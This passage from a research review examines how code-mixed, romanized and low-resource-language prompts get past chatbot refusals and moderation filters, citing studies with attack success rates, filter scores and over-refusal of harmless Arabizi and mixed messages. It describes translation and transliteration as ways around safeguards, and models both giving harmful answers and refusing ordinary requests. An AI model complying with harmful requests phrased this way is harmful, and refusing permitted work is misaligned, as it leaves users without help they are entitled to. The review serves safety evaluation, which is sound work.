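| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.2% | 6.9% | 10.6% | 10.6% |
| DeepSeek | 2.1% | 5.7% | 7.4% | 7.6% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 11.1% | 18.2% | 22.6% | 21.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

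For three of the models, harmful answers became more common as more of the request was translated. Adding a third language made practically no difference. A request with one part in Chinese and the other in Spanish was about as likely to succeed as one with both parts in the same language. These results fit the classifier scores above and suggest that the amount of non-English text matters more than the number of languages.

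It also matters which part is translated. Mistral's refusal rate was 13.7 points lower when the harmful content was in Spanish than when the instruction was. The difference was about 5.3 points for Gemini in both languages and for DeepSeek in Spanish, but none of these three results remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The harmful content is also longer than the instruction, averaging 14.3 characters in Chinese translation compared with 6.1. The effect could therefore come from the role of the translated words or from their number, and Zhou and colleagues say that further tests should match the amount of text.

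Because the connecting words were always in English, every version except the original was mixed to some degree. The averages do not include fluent translations of the whole request, so they cannot show whether a mixed request is more dangerous than one fully in Chinese or Spanish. The study also covers only two foreign languages, both with plenty of training text. GPT-5.4-mini refused at least 97% of the requests in every version, so mixing and translation do not necessarily weaken a model's safety.

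These tests all mix languages within a single prompt, so they don't cover the most common habit in Curaçao and Aruba, which is changing language between messages. They would miss a chatbot that refuses a request in English but answers it when the user asks again in Papiamentu.

### Why mixing is a poor warning sign

A provider that responded to these attacks by flagging every mixed-language message would flag mostly innocent messages if attacks were rare. Suppose a chatbot receives 5,000 mixed-language messages, of which 50 are attacks. The rule would catch all 50 but also flag the 4,950 innocent messages, so 99% of its flags would be wrong.

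A filter that judges what a message asks for would do far better even if it were mediocre. Suppose that it catches 80% of the attacks and wrongly flags 2% of the innocent messages:

| Rule (hypothetical) | Attacks caught | Innocent messages flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag every mixed message | 50 of 50 | 4,950 | 99% |
| Judge the content | 40 of 50 | 99 | 71% |

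The filter would miss ten attacks but spare 4,851 innocent messages. Most of its flags would still be wrong, so it would make sense for them to trigger a closer check rather than an automatic refusal.

The first rule fails even if mixed-language messages are more likely to be attacks. Suppose 1% of mixed-language messages were attacks, compared with 0.1% of single-language messages. A mixed message would be ten times as likely to be an attack, but 99% of mixed messages would still be innocent. If the rate were 1% for both, mixing would not help identify attacks. Nobody has published the real proportions. In Curaçao and Aruba, the rule would have flagged 13 messages from conversations about university and food.

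A provider has more reason to suspect a sentence that mixes words from ten languages. Very few people write like that, so flagging such messages for closer review would bother few bilingual users. The rule would need to allow for translators and language learners, who may paste the same word in ten languages. It would also not catch prompts that mix English with only one other language.

### Training filters on mixed text

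The alternative is to make filters work better on mixed-language messages. PolyGuard scored 5.6 points lower on the ten-language set than on English, while OpenAI's filter scored 8.6 points lower. PolyGuard's score on the mixed text was also higher than OpenAI's on plain English. Kumar and colleagues say that the real chats in PolyGuard's training data made it more robust on mixed text. That is plausible, since people mix languages in real chats, but their averages for each kind of training data come from other tests.

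Training on mixed text could also backfire. Nearly all prompts in a mixed red-team set are harmful, so a filter trained on mixed language only from such prompts could learn to treat mixing itself as a sign of harm. It would then behave much like the rule that flags every mixed message. The training data therefore also needs harmless mixed messages, preferably real ones. WildChat has some, such as the question about how to write an introduction.

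There are signs that mixed language causes false alarms. In *Going PLACES*, a request for a picture of a man holding "igiya", the Hausa word for rope, was flagged as unsafe, while the same request with the English word passed. The filters flagged 1.57% and 4.97% of prompts only in the mixed version. Many of those flags may be similar mistakes, though some could be correct.

There is even less evidence on refusals by chatbots themselves. Zhou and colleagues included 50 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Refusal rates differed by up to 8 percentage points depending on which part of the prompt was translated, but that is only four prompts, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The comparisons were also between mixed versions, so they don't show whether mixing languages increases refusals compared with English.

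None of these studies measured how often chatbots refuse harmless mixed-language messages from real users. Researchers could measure this with the paired design from the previous section, comparing mixed messages from WildChat with their English translations. If a model refuses 1% of the English versions and 2% of the mixed ones, researchers would need roughly 800 to 2,300 messages to have a good chance of detecting the difference. WildChat has about 1.2 million non-English turns, so it would contain enough mixed messages even if only one in 400 of those turns mixed languages.

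## Requests written in Latin letters instead of the native script

Hindi speakers who mix in English words often type the Hindi words in Latin letters too. Many also use Latin letters when writing only in Hindi, such as "aap kaise hain" for आप कैसे हैं ("How are you?"). This romanized text still uses Hindi words and grammar.

*MUTEX* (2026), a system for finding toxic passages in Urdu text, had to handle romanized Urdu because many people have no Urdu keyboard or find Latin letters more convenient. Das, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *Indi-RomCoM*, also mention smartphones, where people spell words as they sound. Friends who message each other in Latin letters have little reason to switch scripts for a chatbot. The habit seems to be growing. *Modeling Romanized Hindi and Bengali* (2025) cites a study of Indian Twitter users in which the share who preferred Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and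 English, rose from 44.9% in 2014 to 56.3% after 2020.

Arabic speakers have a similar habit called Arabizi, in which digits stand for sounds that Latin letters lack, such as 3 for ع and 7 for ح. Russians may write "privet" for привет ("hi") on a foreign keyboard. Most people writing Chinese type the pronunciation in Latin letters, but their phone or computer turns it into characters before they send the message, so the chatbot rarely receives the Latin version.

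### One question, many spellings

Standard transliteration follows fixed rules, so each Hindi word has one Latin spelling. Hardly anyone writes to a chatbot that way. In informal romanization people spell by ear, and in Hinglish they add English words as well:

| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Hindi script | आप कैसे हैं? |
| Standard transliteration | āpa kaise haiṃ? |
| Informal spelling | aap kaise hain? |
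| Another informal spelling | ap kese hen? |
| Hinglish | aapka weekend kaisa tha? ("How was your weekend?") |

Benton and colleagues used a collection of 265,000 words from 11 South Asian languages, in which each word has 2.8 romanized spellings on average. If every word in a five-word request had 2.8 spellings, people could write the request in about 170 ways. A filter that looks for exact words would have to list every common spelling.

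Language models don't look up whole words. A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or word fragments from a fixed list. Different tokenizers cut differently, but the result might look like this:

| Text | Possible tokens |
|---|---|
| आप कैसे हैं | आप · कैसे · हैं |
| aap kaise hain | aap · ka · ise · ha · in |
| ap kese hen | ap · k · ese · hen |

The three versions sound alike and mean the same thing, but they share no tokens. The last token of the third version may even be the token for an English word meaning "chicken".

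A moderation classifier learns which tokens tend to appear in harmful text. If all its Hindi training examples are in Hindi script, it learns nothing directly about romanized spellings such as "kaise" or "kese". It may still recognize a harmful romanized request if its underlying language model was trained on enough romanized Hindi to connect these spellings to the same words in Hindi script. For many languages, little romanized text is available. In the cleaned part of MADLAD-400, a large collection of web text, Benton and colleagues found 1.2 million romanized sentences in Hindi, about 10,100 in Kannada and none in Marathi, Punjabi or Urdu. They suspect that the shortage sustains itself, because developers discard text whose language their software can't identify with confidence, and may then train the next version of that software on what is left.

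Romanized text can also break into more tokens than the same text in its native script. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports that a tokenizer designed for Indian languages needs 1.65 tokens per word for Hindi in its own script and 2.73 for romanized Hindi. For Tamil, the figures are 2.31 and 5.96. The romanized samples followed a standard scheme, so informal spellings may give different results. Tokenizers designed mainly for English can have the opposite problem. *Code-Mixing and Code-Switching for Text in the LLM Era*, a survey by Gupta, Jayarao and colleagues (2026), reports that they often cut words in other scripts into meaningless fragments, in which case Latin letters can help the model.

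### Messages to a maternal health service

The best evidence on romanized messages from real users comes from a health service rather than a general chatbot. *Script Gap* (Khullar, Desai and colleagues, 2025) studied 3,153 WhatsApp messages that pregnant women, mothers and caregivers sent to a non-profit in India. There were 321 messages in English, 1,058 in the native scripts of five Indian languages and Nepali, and 1,774 in romanized forms of those languages. About 82% of the Hindi messages were romanized, as were 73% of those in Telugu, 64% in Punjabi, 45% in Kannada, 41% in Nepali and 39% in Marathi.

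The researchers asked language models to classify each message as emergency, non-emergency or insufficient information, then compared the answers with human annotators' labels. This task matters for safety but involves no harmful requests. It shows whether models understand romanized messages well enough to act on them, and a filter also needs that understanding.

The averages for the four best models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Qwen3-80B and DeepSeek V3) were:

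| | English | Native script | Romanized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies recognized | 68.1% | 66.8% | 65.4% |
| Emergencies judged non-urgent | 16.1% | 21.2% | 15.3% |
| Emergencies judged to lack information | 15.8% | 11.9% | 19.4% |
| Non-emergencies judged to lack information | 20.2% | 12.8% | 25.2% |

The models recognized nearly as many emergencies in romanized messages as in native-script ones, and they were less likely to label a romanized emergency non-urgent. But they labeled far more romanized messages as lacking information. For example, GPT-4o labeled a romanized Hindi question about what to do and avoid in the eighth month of pregnancy too vague to classify, but it classified a similar question in Marathi script and an English request for "8month pregnancy tips".

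Khullar and colleagues also give the share of emergencies recognized in each language for two of the models:

| | GPT-4o, native | GPT-4o, romanized | Qwen3-80B, native | Qwen3-80B, romanized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 75.4% | 70.1% | 78.5% | 64.9% |
| Kannada | 50.0% | 61.2% | 66.2% | 62.7% |
| Marathi | 38.6% | 52.4% | 44.0% | 54.8% |
| Nepali | 74.5% | 65.9% | 73.6% | 70.7% |
| Punjabi | 80.0% | 67.2% | 81.1% | 67.2% |
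| Telugu | 64.9% | 58.3% | 64.7% | 63.0% |
| All six | 60.6% | 64.3% | 65.4% | 63.9% |

GPT-4o did better overall on romanized emergencies than on native-script ones, although it did worse on them in four of the six languages. The different mix of languages in the two sets probably explains the overall result. Kannada and Marathi, its two weakest languages in native script, make up almost half of the native-script messages but only a fifth of the romanized ones.

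Accuracy over all three groups followed a more consistent pattern, with both models doing worse on romanized text than on native script in every language. Qwen3-80B's F1, weighted by group size, fell from 78.2 in native script to 70.5 in romanized text, and GPT-4o's fell from 78.5 to 75.9. The largest drop was Qwen3-80B's in Kannada, from 81.8 to 59.5.

People who type in Latin letters may also ask about different things, so the script might not cause the lower scores. Khullar and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o convert the romanized messages into native script. Qwen3-80B's score rose from 70.5 to 78.0 and GPT-4o's from 75.9 to 80.1, which suggests that the romanized spelling caused most of the drop. They also had GPT-4o translate 453 health prompts into both scripts. Five models scored an average of 5.4 points lower on the romanized versions, even though the content was the same.

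Converting every romanized message to native script before judging it may cause a filter to miss more harmful requests. When the researchers told GPT-4o to rewrite each message in cleaned-up native script and reason step by step, the share of romanized emergencies it recognized fell from 64.3% to 51.7%. The share rose to 69.3% when they used this procedure only for messages that the model had first judged to lack information. A moderation system could likewise give only unclear messages a second check, though nobody seems to have tested this on harmful requests.

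The researchers also examined the written reasoning of another model, Qwen3-32B, on the romanized messages it had misclassified. The model had understood 73% of these messages in Hindi but misunderstood 81% of them in Kannada. A filter could similarly fail on romanized Hindi because its safety training doesn't carry over, and on romanized Kannada because it can't read the text.

### Romanized instructions

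Das and colleagues tested 19 models on seven tasks, such as arithmetic, sentiment analysis and recognizing paraphrases. They took 700 English examples and replaced some of the English with romanized Hindi, Bengali, Gujarati or Tamil, at three levels of mixing. These are the average accuracies for some of the models:

| Model | English | Lightest mixing | Heaviest mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.7% | 63.4% | 61.2% |
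| Sarvam-30B (Indian model) | 64.2% | 59.8% | 56.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 61.4% | 56.2% | 54.1% |
| Mistral-3B | 37.2% | 24.8% | 19.7% |

Most of the loss occurred at the lightest level of mixing. The levels were meant to be 25%, 50% and 75%, but the average share of English words replaced, as measured in the study, was only 25%, 29% and 36%, so it is unsurprising that the later steps mattered less. There was also no version in native script, so it is impossible to tell how much of the drop came from the other language, from mixing or from Latin letters. Three models have identical scores at every level, which looks like an error in the table.

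Most models scored below 50% on the task of detecting toxic text, which Das and colleagues call a critical safety gap. According to their appendix, however, they code-mixed only the label and the explanation, not the toxic text itself. The sample prompt in the main paper does contain an insult in Hinglish, but if the appendix is right, the result does not show that models miss toxic messages in romanized text.

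### Harmful prompts in romanized Arabic and Hindi

*Jailbreaking LLMs with Arabic Transliteration and Arabizi* (2024) reported that GPT-4 directly refused 92.1% of harmful prompts in Arabic script but only 13.3% of the same prompts in transliteration. Unsafe answers rose much less, from 2.5% to 12.1%, because many of the direct refusals were replaced by other kinds of answer, such as refusals with advice.

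Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026), in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, ran a similar test on five small open models, with 210 harmful and 520 harmless prompts. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the standard Arabic prompts in Arabizi:

| Model | Harmful refused, standard Arabic | Harmful refused, Arabizi | Harmless refused, standard Arabic | Harmless refused, Arabizi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
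| ALLaM 7B | 94.8% | 70.0% | 10.8% | 45.0% |
| Fanar 9B | 93.3% | 43.8% | 5.8% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 94.3% | 83.8% | 16.0% | 49.6% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 86.2% | 22.9% | 6.0% | 14.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.6% | 30.0% | 4.0% | 8.3% |

Fanar and the two Qwen models stopped refusing most of the harmful prompts. ALLaM and Llama still refused most of them, but they also refused almost half of the harmless ones. A user with a harmless question in Arabizi would be worse off asking Llama than Fanar, although Llama looks safer in the first two columns.

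The refusal labels, which a model assigned, matched human labels on only 77.5% of the Arabizi answers that people checked, compared with 90% in standard Arabic. If the labelling model mislabelled refusals and non-refusals at the same rate, a chatbot that refused every harmful prompt would appear to refuse 77.5% of them. Labelling error could therefore explain most of ALLaM's drop to 70.0%, but the falls to between 22.9% and 43.8% are much too large for that. People also checked 44 answers that didn't refuse harmful prompts, across all the forms of Arabic, and found that only 25 were harmful. The rest included partial refusals and confused replies.

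People judged 22 of 30 sampled Arabizi prompts natural or mostly natural, six understandable but unnatural, and two invalid or changed in meaning. Real Arabizi could therefore be easier or harder for the models.

Zbib and colleagues then trained the models on refusals in standard Arabic. All five scored about 90% or more on the main test, which is mostly in standard Arabic. Their Arabizi scores also improved, but only to between 34.8% and 88.6%, so safety training in one script evidently carries over only partly to another.

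The main result for Hindi seems to contradict the Arabic results. *IndicJR* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested 12 models in 12 South Asian languages, including Hindi. The average attack success rate was 75.5% in native script and 41.6% in romanized text. But most of the prompts put harmless tasks based on Wikipedia text into wording typical of attacks, and the researchers counted an attack as successful if the model agreed to do the task. The models had to state their decision in a fixed format, and an answer in the wrong format did not count as a success, so romanized text that merely confused a model would have lowered the rate. When the models could answer freely, they complied with nearly everything. The result is therefore weak evidence that romanized harmful requests are safer. It is also weak evidence about informal Hindi, because software produced the romanized spellings by a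 standard method.

The evidence on filters is thinner. *MUTEX* scored only 2.0% lower in F1 on romanized Urdu than on native script. However, about 18% of its dataset is romanized, and it converts romanized words to Urdu script before looking for toxic passages, which gives it advantages over a filter trained only on native script. It also detects toxic wording rather than requests for harmful help. *BanglaShield* (2026) is a filter and benchmark for harmful prompts in native, romanized and mixed Bangla. Its harmless examples come from product reviews, which are easier to tell apart from harmful requests than worried questions about drugs or weapons are.

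Chatbots can answer romanized messages in more than one script, which matters for filters that check replies. *The Invisible Gap* (Sharma, Meesala and colleagues, 2026) asked four models to put 142 harmless exchanges into romanized Hindi, Telugu and Kannada. Gemini 2.5 Flash slipped into Telugu script in 16.9% of its Telugu answers, while GPT-5.5 never did. The study also gives a reason to distrust automatic judges of romanized text. On a 12-point quality scale, a model's ratings differed from native speakers' by about four points on average, and it gave 10.4 points to one answer that a native speaker had given 3.

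### Counting romanized messages in the logs

Nobody seems to have published a count of the romanized messages in WildChat or LMSYS-Chat-1M, or of the harmful ones among them. The shares from the health service can't be applied to these logs, because its users were Indian families on WhatsApp, while WildChat's were mostly people with some connection to IT. The logs' language labels can't be used to count romanized messages either, because WildChat's software never labels romanized Hindi as Hindi.

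A count would have to start with all messages in Latin letters, whatever their label. *KiranaBench* (2026), a test in which language models run a simulated Indian shop, contains a simple rule that researchers could adapt. If an email has too little Hindi script, the rule counts the words that match a list of romanized Hindi words and phrases. The email is classed as Hinglish if at least a tenth of its words match, and as English otherwise. The list leaves out eight words that are also ordinary English words, including "main", "do" and "hi". For chat logs, the list would need many more spellings, and researchers would have to count Hindi and Urdu together because the two languages share so many words.

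Speakers of the languages would then read a sample of the matches. Suppose the rule finds 4,000 messages in WildChat, and 300 of the 400 they read are romanized Hindi or Urdu. The estimated number of romanized Hindi or Urdu messages among the matches is then 3,000. If 15 of the 300 ask for something harmful, the estimated harmful share is 5%, with an uncertainty range of about 3% to 8%. The speakers should judge which messages are harmful themselves, because it is unknown how many harmful romanized messages the logs' moderation classifiers miss. They would also need a release of WildChat that still contains the conversations those classifiers flagged.

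The messages that the rule misses are harder to count. WildChat has roughly 1.4 million user turns labelled English. If the speakers read 3,000 of the turns that the rule didn't match and found no romanized Hindi or Urdu, up to about 0.1% could still be romanized. That would be up to about 1,400 messages, almost half of the estimate. It would help to draw more of the sample from conversations with Indian and Pakistani IP addresses, where such messages are probably most common, and to weight the results accordingly.

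## Low-resource languages in attack studies and in actual use

Much of the concern about chatbot safety outside English goes back to two papers from October 2023. Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, machine-translated 520 harmful English prompts into twelve languages, sent them to GPT-4 and translated the answers back into English. People then labelled each answer as engaging with the request, refusing it or unclear. These are the results for some of the languages:

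| Language | Engaged | Refused | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0% | 99.0% | 0.0% |
| Zulu | 53.1% | 17.1% | 29.8% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.1% | 45.2% | 11.7% |
| Hmong | 28.9% | 4.6% | 66.5% |
| Guarani | 16.0% | 18.3% | 65.8% |
| Bengali | 13.3% | 80.8% | 6.0% |
| Hindi | 6.5% | 91.9% | 1.5% |

People usually cite the paper for its 79% success rate, which is the share of prompts that succeeded in at least one of Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani. No single language reached that rate. If success in each language were independent, the rates in the table would give a combined rate of 84%, so much of the 79% comes from having four tries. The 79% applies to an attacker who switches languages until one works, while the rate for someone who writes only in Zulu is 53%.

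*Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MultiJail, the set of 315 prompts that several of the tests above reuse. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 1.0% of the prompts in English, 3.6% in Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese, 4.1% in Arabic, Korean and Thai, and 10.2% in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. For ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, the rates in the same order were 0.6%, 4.3%, 11.3% and 14.9%.

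Deng and colleagues called this the unintentional scenario, in which ordinary users get past a model's safeguards just by writing in their own language. But the prompts came from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red-team tests, so they may not resemble what ordinary users write. In the intentional scenario, the researchers added a popular English jailbreak text to every prompt. GPT-4's rate of harmful answers rose to 28.3% in English and an average of 40.7% in the other languages.

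The two papers tested the same version of GPT-4 and got nearly the same result for Bengali, 13.3% in one and 12.7% in the other. Their GPT-4 results seem far apart mainly because the first paper includes rarer languages and because four attempts are counted as one. The first paper classifies Bengali as mid-resource and the second as low-resource, so their averages for "low-resource languages" are not comparable.

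### Has the gap shrunk since 2023?

*Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026) tested seven commercial models in Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa and Zulu, using the 47 MultiJail prompts that machine translation preserved best. Only DeepSeek gave harmful answers to more than 10% of the prompts in any language, with 17.4% in Zulu and 13.0% in Swahili. Every model gave harmful answers least often in English, but the differences between languages were not statistically significant.

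Marx and Dunaiski see this as a large improvement over the 2023 Swahili rate of 83.5%, but that rate is for ChatGPT with the jailbreak text added. Without the text, ChatGPT gave harmful answers to 7.9% of the Swahili prompts, so there is no clear sign of improvement in Swahili.

Marx and Dunaiski also tested conversations that build up to a harmful request over several messages. Scripted conversations succeeded 73% of the time in English, 49% in Zulu and 46% in Xhosa. When native speakers led the conversations, the rates rose to 88%, 62% and 58%. They attribute the rise in Zulu and Xhosa to better translation. But the rate rose slightly more in English, which needed no translation, so much of the effect probably came from people adapting to the chatbot's replies.

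In September 2026, Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, repeated the translation test on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. The test used 100 HarmBench prompts, but Gaikwad dropped 25 about copyright because they measured ability rather than safety. The model would reproduce English song lyrics but could not write fluent Yoruba ones. The number of unsafe answers to the other 75 prompts was:

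| Language | Standard prompts (50) | Contextual prompts (25) | All (75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0 | 0 | 0 (0%) |
| Hindi | 2 | 5 | 7 (9.3%) |
| Swahili | 2 | 6 | 8 (10.7%) |
| Bengali | 4 | 4 | 8 (10.7%) |
| Yoruba | 1 | 6 | 7 (9.3%) |
| Tagalog | 2 | 3 | 5 (6.7%) |

In total, 35 of the 375 non-English answers were unsafe (9.3%), compared with none in English. Chance is unlikely to explain this, because even the smallest gap, five to zero for Tagalog, would arise only about 3% of the time if language made no difference.

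The safety labels on the answers are a bigger worry because they came from a small automatic filter, Llama Guard 3 1B, and no speaker of the languages checked them. If the filter wrongly flagged about one in ten harmless answers outside English, that could have produced the entire result. Its mistakes could push the rates up or down, and Deng and colleagues found slightly more harmful answers with machine translation (11.2%) than with human translation (10.2%). Both points weaken Gaikwad's argument that the rates are a lower bound because the prompts were machine-translated.

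Gaikwad contrasts the 9.3% with the 79% from 2023 and suggests that safety training has improved. In the two languages that both tests cover, the rate changed little, from 6.5% to 9.3% in Hindi and from 13.3% to 10.7% in Bengali. The tests used different models and prompts, so neither comparison shows a trend.

### Harmful answers and useless ones

A model that doesn't refuse may still give an unusable answer. Yong and colleagues found that many of GPT-4's answers were coherent and harmful, but less detailed than those it gave to an English jailbreak. GPT-4 sometimes misunderstood the request, for example by explaining what a computer virus is instead of helping to spread one, or by taking a request for a hacking script to mean a theatre script. The researchers did not report testing whether any of the harmful instructions would work.

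Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TukaBench*, counted off-target answers separately in a test of 16 models. Native speakers corrected machine translations of the prompts, and many of the prompts concern African places and institutions. These are the average results for six African languages and for some of the models:

| Model | Harmful, English | Harmful, African | Refused, English | Refused, African | Off-target, English | Off-target, African |
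|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 5.8% | 9.3% | 90.7% | 83.1% | 3.5% | 7.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.9% | 32.6% | 81.0% | 43.4% | 5.0% | 24.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.9% | 7.5% | 80.7% | 79.9% | 8.4% | 12.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.1% | 2.4% | 76.0% | 53.6% | 21.9% | 44.0% |
| All 16 models | 15.8% | 17.2% | 78.1% | 62.7% | 6.1% | 20.1% |

On average, refusals fell by 15 points, but harmful answers rose by only 1.4 points. Off-target answers replaced nearly all of the lost refusals. Counting every non-refusal as a successful attack would have made the safety gap appear far larger.

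GPT-4.1 assigned these labels, and it matched the majority of native speakers on only 65% of the answers they checked. Agreement ranged from 80% in Swahili to 57% in Amharic. The small rise in harmful answers could therefore be the result of labelling errors. Such errors are less likely to explain the increase for Claude Haiku 4.5, whose rate more than doubled.

The subject of a request mattered as well as its language. Akinode and colleagues translated 100 standard prompts, then adapted the same prompts to African settings before translating them. Averaged over all seven of their African languages, the rates of harmful answers were:

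| Model | Original, English | Original, African | Adapted, English | Adapted, African |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3% | 15% | 23% | 28% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1% | 3% | 7% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 4% | 11% | 8% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0% | 19% | 12% | 20% |

GPT-4o's rate rose by 20 points when the prompts were given an African setting but kept in English, and by 12 points when the original prompts were translated. A Nigerian who writes to a chatbot in English may therefore face part of the risk that these studies attribute to African languages.

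Off-target answers are poor protection because they can disappear as a model learns the language. On Amharic prompts about local matters, Grok's off-target answers fell from 50% in version 3 to 27% in version 4.3, while its harmful answers rose from 13% to 18%.

Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *AfriGuard*, use the term "incidental non-assistance" for cases where a model fails to help because its language is poor, not because it recognized the danger. They had GPT-5.6 Sol rate answers to harmful and harmless prompts in ten African languages. Llama 3.1 8B scored 74 out of 100 for language quality in English and 8 in the African languages. Its score for handling risk also fell, from 76 to 32, so poor language did not make it look safe by this measure. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 99 for handling risk in English and 97 in the African languages, though the judge was from the same model family. *LLM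 Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review of the field, also reports that models follow instructions less reliably and less safely in languages with fewer resources.

### Does English safety training carry over?

Developers do most safety training in English and hope that it also works in other languages. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, looked for signs of this inside four small models. Each layer of a model represents a prompt as a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these lists for harmful English prompts and subtracted the average for harmless ones. Earlier work had linked this difference to refusal. They then calculated the same difference in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, and measured how much of the English one it contained:

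share retained = (English difference · other language's difference) ÷ (English difference · English difference)

The dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. If the differences are identical, the share is 100%. If they are unrelated, it is about zero, and if they point in opposite directions, it is negative. For translated prompts, the shares in one of the middle layers of three of the models were:

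| Language | Mistral | Llama | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twi | 3.7% | 5.8% | 8.6% |
| Hausa | −0.6% | −1.6% | 1.0% |
| Amharic | 2.1% | −7.4% | −1.2% |
| Swahili | −7.4% | 27.3% | −1.1% |

Prompts localized by native speakers gave similar results, including 27.7% for Swahili in Llama. Oppong and colleagues conclude that the models often represent the meaning of a harmful prompt without connecting it to refusal. In one example, Mistral answered a harmful Swahili request in correct, coherent Swahili, so it had evidently represented the request's meaning.

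For Twi and Amharic, though, poor comprehension could also explain the low shares, because a model that can't tell harmful text from harmless text would show little difference between them. The study doesn't include a language like French for comparison, so it is unclear how low a share of 5% is. It is also unclear how well the measure predicts behaviour. Llama retained by far the largest share in Swahili, yet in Gaikwad's test of a Llama model, Swahili had as many unsafe answers as any other language.

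### Filters in African languages

Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026), in *UbuntuGuard*, tested whether filters can apply local rules. They started from English questions written by 155 experts in six African countries, including doctors, teachers and religious leaders. Language models turned these into rules for a chatbot and conversations that obeyed or broke them, and Google Translate put both into ten African languages. The F1 scores were:

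| Filter | Everything in English | African conversation, English rules | Everything in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
| PolyGuard | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| CultureGuard | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |

The middle column is probably closest to practice, since a company can keep its rules in English whatever language its users write in. Translating the conversation lowered the largest filter's score by about 14 points, and translating the rules as well lowered it by another 30. The last column therefore overstates how badly that filter handles translated conversations.

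Azime and colleagues tested how often filters miss harmful prompts and how often they flag harmless ones. A language model wrote two harmless and two harmful prompts for each local scenario, and native speakers labelled them. A filter therefore can't score well by flagging every prompt on a sensitive topic. Nearly half of the filters had an F1 of 53 or less in the African languages, barely better than guessing. Llama Guard and WildGuard mostly missed harmful prompts, while the others mostly flagged harmless ones. One product could thus underprotect a Hausa speaker while another blocks their harmless requests.

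### How many people write in these languages

All these prompts come from tests, and the public logs contain little comparable data. Zhao and colleagues found 68 languages with more than 100 user messages each in WildChat, but they gave no counts for individual rare languages. About 388,000 turns (14.69%) are in languages outside the top six. That total includes Portuguese, Arabic and Japanese, so it is only a loose upper limit for rare languages.

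Most of WildChat's labels for a rare language can be wrong, so a search by label would not reliably find conversations in that language. Lingua, the tool that assigned the labels, also has no label for Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Guarani, Hausa, Igbo or Amharic. Zulu is the only one of the four rarest languages in the 2023 GPT-4 test that can be searched for by label in WildChat.

There seem to be no newer company or survey figures on how many messages chatbots receive in languages like Zulu, Hausa or Twi. We can't infer this from the number of speakers. Each of the seven languages in *TukaBench* has more than ten million speakers, but many of those people also speak English or French and may use that with a chatbot instead.

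The students in Curaçao and Aruba wrote mostly in English, even though Papiamentu is the main language at home for 78.8% of Curaçao's population, according to figures cited by Bush and colleagues. They did not report feeling less comfortable switching languages with a chatbot than with a person, so it is more likely that they expected better answers in English. Bush and colleagues cite research in which English prompts got better results than Bengali, Hindi or Urdu ones on the same tasks. People who speak only a rare language can't switch, and may give up on chatbots.

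### Are these attacks unrealistic?

One could argue from this lack of visible use that developers should give attacks in rare languages low priority. Few messages are in these languages, so few harmful messages are. There are three common replies, each to a different part of this argument: attackers can translate without speaking the language, the public logs are out of date, and speakers deserve protection however few they are.

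WildChat probably contains few messages in each rare language, but current chatbot traffic may contain more. About three quarters of the conversations in the 2024 release were with GPT-3.5, which gave off-target answers to 44% of the African-language prompts in *TukaBench*, compared with 8% for GPT-5.2. Speakers now have much more reason to use their own language, though nobody has published evidence that they do. Attackers who translate their requests into these languages would also add some messages. The duty to protect speakers applies however many messages there are.

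A language with little ordinary traffic can still have many harmful messages, because attackers may choose it precisely because it gets past a chatbot's safeguards. Suppose a service receives 1,000 Zulu messages from ordinary users, and 3% of them are harmful. If one attacker then sends 520 harmful prompts translated into Zulu, the number of harmful messages rises from 30 to 550, or 36% of the total.

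But attackers often have easier options. In the 2023 test, an English jailbreak text worked on 56% of the prompts, slightly more than Zulu did, and needed no translation. In Marx and Dunaiski's test, long conversations also worked better in English than in Zulu. Translation is more worrying when combined with other methods, because it raised GPT-4's rate of harmful answers even when the prompt already included the jailbreak text.

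Whether a language with few harmful requests should get low priority depends on whether a developer looks at the number of harmful answers or the share of requests that get one. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 1% of a million harmful English requests and to 10% of 1,000 harmful Zulu requests. English accounts for 10,000 harmful answers and Zulu for 100, but each Zulu request is ten times as likely to get one. For requests for help with a weapon, even the number of harmful answers is a poor guide to priority, because a single answer could endanger people who have never used the chatbot.

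In other cases, the person at risk is the user. In one of Deng and colleagues' examples, ChatGPT refused a question about hiding self-harm in English and Chinese but tended to answer it unsafely in Thai and Swahili. Someone asking that question needs a safe answer, however many other people write in their language.

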